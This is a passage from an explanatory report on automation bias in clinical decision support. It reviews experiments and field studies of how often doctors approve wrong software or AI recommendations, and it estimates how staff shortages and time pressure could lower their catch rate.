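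Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, tested 105 junior doctors in internal and emergency medicine at teaching conferences. The doctors heard a short case, read an ECG and chose a treatment. Some of the ECGs carried a wrong computer interpretation and the others had none, which gave the study a comparison group.

The wrong interpretation had no measurable effect on how the doctors read the ECG, but it did affect the treatment they chose. Southern and Arnsten found that 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among doctors who agreed that the tracing showed too little blood reaching the heart, 54% of those who saw the wrong interpretation recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who didn't. The study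 used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be peculiar to that case. Still, a clinic that tests its doctors by asking for a diagnosis could miss the harm, so it would need to look at what they order.

ECGs also provide evidence from working clinics, where the software itself made the mistakes. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers primary care records from one Swedish region. The software diagnosed one of these two abnormal heart rhythms in 988 patients and was wrong in 89. The primary care doctors left 36 of the 89 mistakes uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they didn't need.

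The doctors' catch rate was therefore about 60%. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites another clinical study in which doctors accepted false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That would be a catch rate of about 75%. Both rates are better than most of the experimental ones, perhaps because the doctors had real patients and the tracing in front of them. Neither figure shows how many of these patients the doctors would have misdiagnosed without the computer. The Swedish researchers also had to rely on what doctors wrote in the record.

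For a clinic, the number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on the software as well as the doctors:

wrong approvals per day = recommendations per day × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

The doctor in the earlier example reviews forty items a day, 1 in 100 of them wrong. If she catches 75% of the wrong items, she approves one about every ten working days, and if she catches 60%, about every six. If she caught only about 36%, as the students did with false alarms, she would approve one about every four days. Halving the software's error rate would halve how often she approves a wrong item, provided she didn't become less careful as a result.

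Not every wrong approval harms someone. In Sweden, only one in three uncorrected misdiagnoses led to wrong treatment, because a doctor still had to decide to prescribe. Software that also fills in the prescription removes that separate decision.

### Pooled estimates

*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), is the usual source for an overall figure. It covered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other work with computers. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), wrong advice from clinical decision support increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in the pooled results.

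The wording suggests that the 26% is a relative increase in mistakes, not the share of wrong advice that doctors accept. If so, a doctor who would make 20 mistakes in 100 difficult cases on her own would make about 25 with wrong advice. In Lyell's study, the same calculation gives a 58% increase in omission errors, and false alarms multiplied commission errors almost ninefold. An average over such different tasks is little help in predicting what will happen on a particular screen.

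Recent reviews don't provide a better number. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found thirteen studies that separated right from wrong advice. Wrong advice often lowered performance, and experts were less likely to follow it, but the review didn't combine the results into one estimate. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a meta-analysis of how people perform when they work with language models. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain, and ask for future trials to prioritize measures of safety and error. For now, anyone who wants an estimate has to take it from the experiment that most resembles their own approval step.

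### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating results such as Qazi's as evidence of automation bias, because wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A junior doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a consultant may well follow it. Qazi's trial compares flawed with unflawed advice from the same chatbot, so it can't show whether doctors are more influenced by a chatbot than by other sources.

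To determine whether doctors accept wrong advice more often when it comes from software, researchers would need to give them the same error in the same words, telling some that it came from software and others that it came from a colleague. If more doctors followed the advice attributed to software, that attribution would be increasing acceptance. Equal rates would mean that the problem is wrong advice in general.

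Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already done much of this with chest X-rays. They showed eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong.

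Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups of doctors. Accuracy was slightly higher when the advice was labelled as coming from a radiologist rather than an AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, Zwaan and colleagues are probably right that much of what researchers call automation bias is a more general tendency to go along with advice, though the AI label could still have a modest extra effect.

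The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but followed it just as often. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a recent pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found a similar split. Participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them. As with the pilots and the engine alert, these clinicians' stated views were a poor guide to their actions. High acceptance is not universal, however. The same paper cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

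Such experiments give a clinic little reason to look for gullible doctors and retrain them. Gaube and colleagues report that 28% of the radiologists went wrong on every case with wrong advice and another 28% got every such case right, but each radiologist saw only two of these cases. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of being misled on each case, about a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter would have got both right. The results are close to that, so they provide little evidence either way on whether some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others.

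The differences between cases may be more useful. Wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was in a part of the image that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. By analogy, a clinic might check most closely the facts its doctors already tend to miss, such as an old kidney result.

Gaube's experiment doesn't fully reproduce the choice between software and a colleague. It had no group without advice. Doctors also normally ask a colleague about only some patients, after looking at the case themselves, while software can advise on every patient before the doctor has formed a view. It can also repeat one mistake across a whole clinic in a morning. Even if a doctor is equally likely to believe either source on a given case, the software may mislead her far more often.

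The patient with weak kidneys gets the wrong drug whichever explanation is right, so the objection matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to advice in general, warning them about AI in particular may do little, but getting them to check the kidney result would also protect the patient from a colleague's mistake.

### From experiments to a clinic

Researchers planted errors far more often than most clinics would tolerate. The advice was wrong in half of the cases with alerts in Lyell's experiment, half of the cases for Qazi's flawed-advice group and 30% of Dratsch's test images. A quarter of Gaube's suggestions were wrong. Researchers use such high rates because, with one error in 100 recommendations, a participant would need to review hundreds of cases to see a handful of mistakes.

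Frequent errors could make the results too optimistic, because people who keep noticing mistakes may grow suspicious, whereas a doctor whose software has been right for two weeks has little reason to. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias. If the same holds for doctors, the catch rate would fall as the software improved, and the calculation above would overestimate the benefit of improving it.

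Other features of the experiments could make their results too pessimistic. No patient could be harmed, so participants had less reason to be careful, and some were students with little experience of prescribing. In a clinic, the patient may mention her kidney disease, and a pharmacist may question the dose before she takes the first tablet.

Written cases probably make advice easier to check because the researcher has put everything relevant on a page or two, so participants don't have to search through ten years of records. But the format probably also makes checking harder, because participants can't ask questions, examine the patient or recall having met them before.

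Alerts give the strongest reason not to apply the experimental percentages to hospitals. Lyell's students followed 64% of false alarms, yet O'Sullivan and colleagues put the override rate for drug-interaction alerts in practice at about 80%. The students saw only a few alerts, which the researchers had described as highly accurate, whereas working doctors see many that don't matter. Doctors can therefore give too little weight to the kind of alert that students trusted too much.

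Most of these experiments also tested diagnosis or image interpretation. Lyell's tested prescribing, but its wrong advice was to leave a drug out. None tested whether a doctor would sign a filled-in order for the wrong drug.

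## Judging treatment recommendations in experiments and in working clinics

Experiments on treatment choices are closer to an approval step than experiments on X-rays are, but their results depend on what the researchers counted as a wrong treatment. Many treatment decisions don't have an answer as clear as the one for the woman with weak kidneys, who shouldn't get nitrofurantoin.

### What counts as a wrong treatment

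When software proposes an antidepressant for a patient with depression, several other drugs might work equally well. According to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*, US psychiatric guidelines suggest four first-line options, average response rates are similar across classes, and the effect may not show for 4 to 12 weeks. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* puts the usual response rate at about 42% to 53%. A sensible choice therefore fails about half the time, so a patient's lack of improvement after two months is weak evidence that the doctor should not have approved the drug.

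The patient's wishes also matter. A sedating antidepressant might suit someone who can't sleep but be unacceptable to someone who drives a bus at dawn. The software can't take the patient's job into account unless someone has entered it in the record.

Researchers have to decide what counts as wrong advice before they can measure how much of it doctors accept. A panel of experts can rate each drug in advance, but this marks doctors as wrong even when they have a good reason to disagree with the panel. Labelling only extreme doses as wrong leaves less to argue about, but extreme doses are easier to spot. Reviewers can read the records afterwards, but they can't see anything the clinician didn't write down. Patients' outcomes are the least open to dispute, but bad outcomes are rare in primary care, so a trial needs thousands of patients.

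Advice can also be correct for the condition the software assesses but wrong for the patient. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. The tool assessed only the severity of the COVID-19. In two of the ten cases, it recommended discharge although the patient needed admission for another reason, such as kidney trouble after chemotherapy. A test that scored the tool only on COVID-19 would have missed these errors.

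Even with an agreed standard, acceptance is not always yes or no. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, and that a wrong diagnosis from the software may still prompt a useful test. This is a reason to score an approval step by the final order instead of by the click to accept or override. If the software proposes the wrong drug at the wrong dose and the doctor corrects only the dose, a count of overrides records a success even though the patient still gets the wrong drug.

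Replies to patients raise the same difficulty, since a message telling someone to keep taking their tablets is a treatment recommendation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Researchers commonly measured how much clinicians changed the text. Heavy editing is poor evidence that clinicians catch most errors, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and shorten the second paragraph without noticing that the dose in the third is wrong.

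The comparison of AI and physician recommendations at K Health needs the same care, because a doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation may have caught a mistake or overruled good advice.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), five specialists in psychiatric drugs scored 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Then 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, each chose a drug in 17 written cases. The researchers reused the five patients under new names and ages.

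Five of the 17 cases had no advice, and the other 12 had a list of five drugs with one highlighted as the recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. They attributed each one to a different model so that participants wouldn't form a view of how reliable "the AI" was.

| Advice | Clinicians' average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
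| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

Wrong advice lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but the gain from right advice was too small to distinguish from chance. The test was fairly gentle, because the list still contained other reasonable drugs when the highlighted one was wrong.

Correct advice helped so little because most clinicians didn't follow it. A clinician who always chose the highlighted drug would have averaged 0.667, nearly twice what the clinicians scored with or without help. They lost much more, by the panel's standard, from ignoring correct advice than from accepting incorrect advice.

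That conclusion depends on the panel's ratings being sound. Without advice, the clinicians averaged less than the 0.5 that the panel gave to a fair choice, although they typically had ten years' experience of prescribing antidepressants. Either experienced psychiatrists choose badly, or the panel defined the best drug too narrowly. If the definition was too narrow, the clinicians' independence did less harm to their hypothetical patients than the scores suggest.

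Scepticism about the software did not protect clinicians from error. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity, yet greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores. Clinicians also did not notice when they were doing worse, and their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Adding an explanation to the wrong advice did not prevent the drop in performance.

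### When a tool stops being worth having

The scores from Jacobs and colleagues can be used to estimate how often a tool may be wrong before it does more harm than good. Right advice raised the average score by 0.027, and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. Each wrong recommendation therefore cancelled the benefit of about two right ones. The gains and losses balance at this share of wrong recommendations:

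break-even share = gain when right ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

With these figures, that is 0.027 ÷ 0.085, or about 32%. The table shows the calculation for 100 recommendations. The last column shows the result if a point lost to wrong advice does five times as much harm as a point gained does good.

| Wrong recommendations in 100 | Points gained from right advice | Points lost to wrong advice | Net | Net if losses count five times |
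|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 | −3.6 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 1.9 | about 0 | −7.4 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 2.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 |

A third of the advice in the experiment was wrong, which put it almost exactly at the break-even point. Clinicians averaged 0.356 over all the cases with advice and 0.357 without it. The advice led them to choose better drugs for some of the invented patients and worse drugs for others, so the nearly equal averages don't show that doctors ignored the tool or that it was harmless.

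The 32% is a rough figure. The true gain from right advice could be zero, in which case any wrong advice would make the tool harmful. If the gain were twice what the experiment measured, the tool could be wrong 48% of the time before it did more harm than good.

The weight given to losses matters at least as much. The panel's scale stopped at 0, so a poor choice of drug and one that might kill the patient could get the same score. If losses count five times as much, the break-even share falls from 32% to about 9%. Each clinic has to choose its own weight by judging how bad its software's typical mistakes are, because there is no correct value to look up. For anticoagulants, a weight of five may well be too low.

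The loss figure already accounts for the bad advice that clinicians rejected. If tired or hurried clinicians rejected less of it, the loss would grow and the break-even share would fall, even with the same software.

### Setting doses in intensive care

Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Nobody has established the best doses for a given patient, so researchers can't score a doctor's prescription as right or wrong. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) instead measured how much AI advice changed the doses doctors prescribed.

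In a computer-based experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed both treatments for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, up or down, from what doctors chose without advice. Other doctors' doses shifted it by 70 ml an hour, which wasn't statistically significant.

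This result suggests but doesn't establish that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues. The colleagues' doses were real and differed from the AI's, so the doctors were responding to different numbers as well as different sources. Gaube's X-ray experiment is a better test because it used the same advice under both labels. Experience and enthusiasm for AI made little or no difference to how closely doctors followed the suggestions.

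Advice didn't reliably make the doctors more consistent either. Their prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than they would have given unaided, but varied more when it was higher, presumably because some doctors followed the suggestion and others resisted it. A department that buys such a tool to standardise treatment could end up with more varied prescriptions for some patients.

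*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same research group, tested how doctors responded to safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The 38 doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw the AI's doses and prescribed again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

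The researchers defined "unsafe" recommendations as extreme overdoses and underdoses. They first tested the cases on other doctors, and the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports 93% agreement with the labels.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. The 29% excludes such requests, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with it. Counting those requests also assumes that a senior colleague is free to answer, and an understaffed unit may not have one. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%.

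A catch rate of 83% is better than the 60% and 75% for misread ECGs in working clinics. Several features of the simulation probably helped:

- The wrong doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the result.
- The doctors had already chosen a dose of their own, so they had something to compare the advice with.
- They had about seven minutes per patient and no time pressure.
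- The researchers asked them outright whether they would stop the treatment.

A doctor working through a queue of filled-in orders has none of these advantages.

Data from eye-tracking glasses, usable for half the doctors, suggest how they caught the errors. They looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't go back to the chart or the monitor any more than usual. They seem to have recognised a strange number without checking it against the patient. That works when a dose is far too high, but it wouldn't help with the nitrofurantoin prescription, where the dose is ordinary and only the blood test shows the problem.

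The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped also matters, because most recommendations in a clinic are safe. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the 10, along with about 287 safe ones. Many of those stops would do no harm, since a doctor may prefer her own dose, but each would take time that the tool was supposed to save.

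### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. They enter a diagnosis or prescription themselves, rather than starting from a pre-filled order, and the clinics' AI Consult tool then comments on it. The tool used the language model GPT-4o in both studies described here. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

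If the physician closes the red alert and carries on, her own plan stands. Rejecting the advice therefore takes the least effort, so default acceptance is much less of a danger here than ignoring the advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had randomly assigned to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, treatment errors were 12.7% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%), or one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

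In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, a difference that could have been chance. Clinicians using it left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged them generally good, and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool.

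Managers can therefore raise acceptance substantially. But ranking clinicians by their unresolved red alerts gives them no credit for rejecting a wrong alert, so it could also increase commission errors. A clinic that copies Penda's method would do well to review a sample of rejected alerts and credit the sound rejections.

The green ticks carry a different risk. The raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the software last marked the treatment green, compared with 68.1% where it last marked it red. The colours were therefore informative, but a clinician who took green as an all-clear would make an omission error in perhaps a third of the green visits.

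All these percentages depend on raters who often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement shouldn't by itself favour either group. It is more worrying that they saw only the notes, because AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

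In the summer of 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a more direct test of whether patients benefit, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

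Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the true effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. This rules out a large benefit or a large increase in treatment failure over two weeks, but not a modest benefit.

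Reviewers of 2,000 visits, however, had 71% higher odds of judging the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. There are at least two possible reasons why the trial found no matching improvement in outcomes. Most patients at such clinics get better whatever the treatment plan, so with failure at 2%, an improvement would have been hard to detect. Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Antibiotic prescribing for fever, which the researchers measured directly, hardly changed.

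A two-week average could also miss a rare but important benefit. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if AI Consult had not flagged a problem. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case can't show how often this happens. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm, although reviewers attributed none of its 33 serious adverse events to the tool.

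Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts and what the clinicians did about them:

| Experts' judgement | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician didn't follow it | 23.2% |
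| Clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice that the same experts had rated safe. Presumably the clinicians had followed only part of that advice or none of it. At Penda, then, neglecting good advice was a much bigger problem than accepting bad advice, as it was for the psychiatrists choosing antidepressants.

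The 4.2% is well below the 32% break-even share, and also below the 9% that applies if losses count five times. The comparison is rough because both break-even shares come from psychiatrists reading invented cases. The 4.2% also covers only the red alerts that appeared, not problems that AI Consult failed to flag. The totals don't show how many of the 42 unsafe alerts clinicians followed, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

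### When a physician examines the same patient

When reviewers judge a tool from the notes alone, they may mistake better writing for better treatment. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested for this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Twenty-one community health workers examined patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician judged the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

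The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them give better care, but the physicians saw little difference. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%, and the share with a wrong or unnecessary medicine stayed at about 21%. Tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

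For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also compared the two plans, using only the written notes and test results. The share of plans in which they found errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined those patients put the difference at 3.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the examining physicians had reported serious harm or a marked change between plans, so the sizes of these differences don't apply to patients in general. But both groups judged the same plans, and the academic physicians saw a much larger improvement.

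Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians who had met the patients may have doubted that the patients would keep to a more aggressive treatment. Whether a prescription is right depends partly on the patient's willingness to take the tablets, which rarely appears in the notes. The improved treatment ratings at Penda also came from people reading records, so they should be treated with some caution.

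The Kano study also measured how well the health workers sorted good advice from bad, which is the purpose of an approval step. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. A recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan toward the physician's own tests and prescriptions as away from them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that moved their plans closer to the physician's. They reported model errors in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because reporting one meant writing an explanation.

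Physicians might do better, since these health workers had only a three-year diploma and knew that nobody would act on their plans. But the result shows how a reviewer can reject two-thirds of a tool's advice and still add almost no protection. If she rejects good and bad recommendations at nearly the same rate, fewer of both reach the patient, and the advice she approves is hardly better than the software's advice overall.

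## Working out what a staff shortage does to review

The intensive-care doctors who stopped 83% of the unsafe doses in Festor's simulation had about seven minutes for each patient and no queue. A family doctor whose only colleague is off sick has much less time. She seems likely to let more wrong advice through, but sources differ in how certain they are about this effect. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, state without qualification that high workload and time constraints make automation bias more likely. Health Education England, in guidance for the National Health Service, says only that uncritical acceptance of AI advice is "potentially due to time pressure". Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing editorial, still lists the effect of fatigue on nurses' decisions when using software as a question for research.

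The cautious versions of the argument fit the evidence better. The argument depends on three claims: a shortage leaves less time for each decision, doctors with less time check less, and doctors who check less accept more wrong advice. The first claim is mostly arithmetic, and the evidence that hurried doctors check less is indirect. There is direct evidence that people who check less make more errors.

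### When one of two doctors is away

Suppose two doctors share a daily queue of 180 recommendations, and each has 360 minutes to review them. Together they have 720 minutes, or 4 minutes per recommendation. If one is away and the other takes the whole queue, she has 2 minutes for each. Six hours of review is most of a working day, so the example fits a doctor who supervises a team of assistants, as at Akido, better than one who also sees her own patients.

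Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and that the catch rate falls from 70% to 40% when the time halves. All these figures are assumed. Nine of the 180 recommendations are wrong, so the number that become orders is:

with both doctors: 9 × (1 − 0.70) = 2.7 a day

with one doctor: 9 × (1 − 0.40) = 5.4 a day

The software makes the same nine mistakes on both days, but the doctor misses twice as many of them on the short-staffed day. The doubling comes entirely from the assumed fall in the catch rate. The table shows the results under other assumptions, and how much it matters whether a doctor is away for a day or a post is vacant.

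| Catch rate when one doctor reviews alone | Wrong approvals that day | In a five-day week with one such day | In a five-day week with one doctor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no fall) | 2.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 15.3 | 22.5 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 16.2 | 27.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

None of the experiments described below measured the catch rate at both two and four minutes, so a clinic can't use them to work out which row applies to it.

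The halved time is an assumption too. The remaining doctor could stay late, ask a pharmacist to take the prescription renewals, or cancel visits so that fewer recommendations arrive. She could also keep to 4 minutes each, review 90 and leave the other 90 for tomorrow, when another 180 will arrive. The shortage would then cause delays, and some patients would go without treatment while their orders wait. A clinic can find out what its own doctors do by comparing how long each item stayed open on fully staffed and short-staffed days, although an open screen doesn't prove that anyone was reading it.

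She could also divide her time unevenly. Suppose she spends 4 minutes on each of the 60 recommendations that look riskiest, 240 minutes in all, and 1 minute on each of the other 120. Assume she catches 70% of the errors in the first group and 20% in the second. If the risky group holds six of the nine errors, she passes 4.2 in total, compared with 5.4 when she spreads her time evenly. If she judges risk no better than chance, the group holds only three errors and she passes 5.7, which is slightly worse. On these numbers, sorting helps only if the risky group holds at least four of the nine errors.

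### Experiments with less time

For the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), Goddard planned to test general practitioners under time pressure but dropped that condition because too few doctors responded. The experiment therefore doesn't show the effect of time pressure, but it does provide a baseline. Twenty-six general practitioners each prescribed for 20 patients described in writing, first alone and then after seeing advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. In 5.2% of cases, the doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one.

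That 5.2% is 27 of the 520 cases, and it looks small partly because the 520 include cases where wrong advice couldn't have done any harm. The advice was wrong in 156 cases. If the doctors had been right in about half of those beforehand, wrong advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 79 cases. Assuming wrong advice caused every switch, it did so in about a third of them.

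In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did impose a time limit. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The percentage matters for treatment because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an estimate from a working AI system. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

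The researchers counted an expert as misled if the expert's estimate started on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test, and moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. They also calculated how far each expert moved from the original estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it).

| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
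| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Cases in which the AI misled the expert | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown made the experts stay closer to the AI's estimate, whether it was right or wrong, and this increase in reliance was statistically significant. They didn't go wrong more often, but when the AI misled them, their answers were further from the truth than without the countdown. This last difference is based on 19 cases under each condition, and Rosbach and colleagues didn't test it for significance.

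The two equal counts are weaker evidence than they look. With so few cases, the experiment could not have reliably detected a rise in the rate from about 7% to about 11% (a rough calculation that ignores differences between experts). The 25% threshold can also miss serious errors. An expert who was right to say 60% and then followed the AI down to 40% wouldn't count as misled, because both figures are above 25%.

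### Why a countdown is unlike a short-staffed shift

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of specimens they have to assess, rather than from a timer on each one. A countdown could therefore be harsher or milder than the real pressure. It is harsher in that a doctor with a long queue can spend ten seconds on an easy item and save five minutes for a hard one, which a countdown prevents. It is milder in that ten images at ten seconds each come to less than two minutes of timed work, which can't reproduce the ninth hour of a shift.

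The pathologists also had all the evidence in one image, whereas the decisive blood test for the woman with weak kidneys is two screens away. Time pressure may cause most of its harm because the doctor never opens that result, which an experiment using a single image can't measure.

The single interruption in Lyell's study, which had no measurable effect on automation bias, is also a poor substitute for a staff shortage. A doctor covering for an absent colleague may take a dozen phone calls in a morning, some about the patients whose orders she is reviewing.

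A shortage could also lower the covering doctor's catch rate even if she still had four minutes for each item. She reviews orders for her colleague's patients, whom she may never have met, so she won't remember that one of them has kidney disease, and she can't ask the colleague.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe conditions much closer to such a shift. They write that people are least likely to catch the software's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. The paper is summarizing earlier work here, though, and reports no measurements of its own. AHRQ likewise cites research in which cognitive overload was associated with more task errors and could promote "default thinking" in place of conscious analysis. Both sources make the worry about understaffing more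 plausible, but neither gives a figure for how many more wrong recommendations a tired doctor would approve.

### What happens when people check less

The most direct evidence on checking comes from Lyell's study of 120 medical students. For *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), the same research group later examined the logs showing when each student opened the drug reference, excluding the interrupted cases.

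When the software failed to flag the dangerous prescription, students who didn't open the reference for that medicine missed the danger more often than students who did. Students who didn't look up a falsely flagged medicine were also more likely to leave it out needlessly. But even among students who opened the right reference, 46% missed the danger when the software failed to flag it, and 46% followed the false alarm.

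Students who acted on a false alarm also spent a smaller share of their time on the references (23.6%) than those who did not (29.7%).

The researchers think reduced checking very likely caused the errors. They may be right, but they didn't assign students to check more or less. A student who knows her pharmacology may look up the right drug because she already suspects it, and her knowledge would then explain both the checking and the correct answer. The evidence that the software affected checking is stronger, because every student worked with and without it, in random order. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine with faulty software than with none.

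In the logs, students also appear to have spread about the same amount of checking over more medicines when the list was longer. They took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds over cases with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds over those with eight. They spent 33.6% of their time on references in the short cases and 19.5% in the long ones. That comes to about 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or roughly 18 seconds per medicine against 8. The calculation is rough, since it combines medians with averages from a smaller set of cases, but the drop is large, and it occurred without a time limit.

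A doctor with a double queue might well do the same. But the students didn't miss more dangerous prescriptions in the long cases than in the short ones, and they were about as likely to open the reference for the medicine that mattered. They may have chosen sensibly what to look up, or they may already have been missing so many when the software failed (more than three-quarters) that they had little room to get worse.

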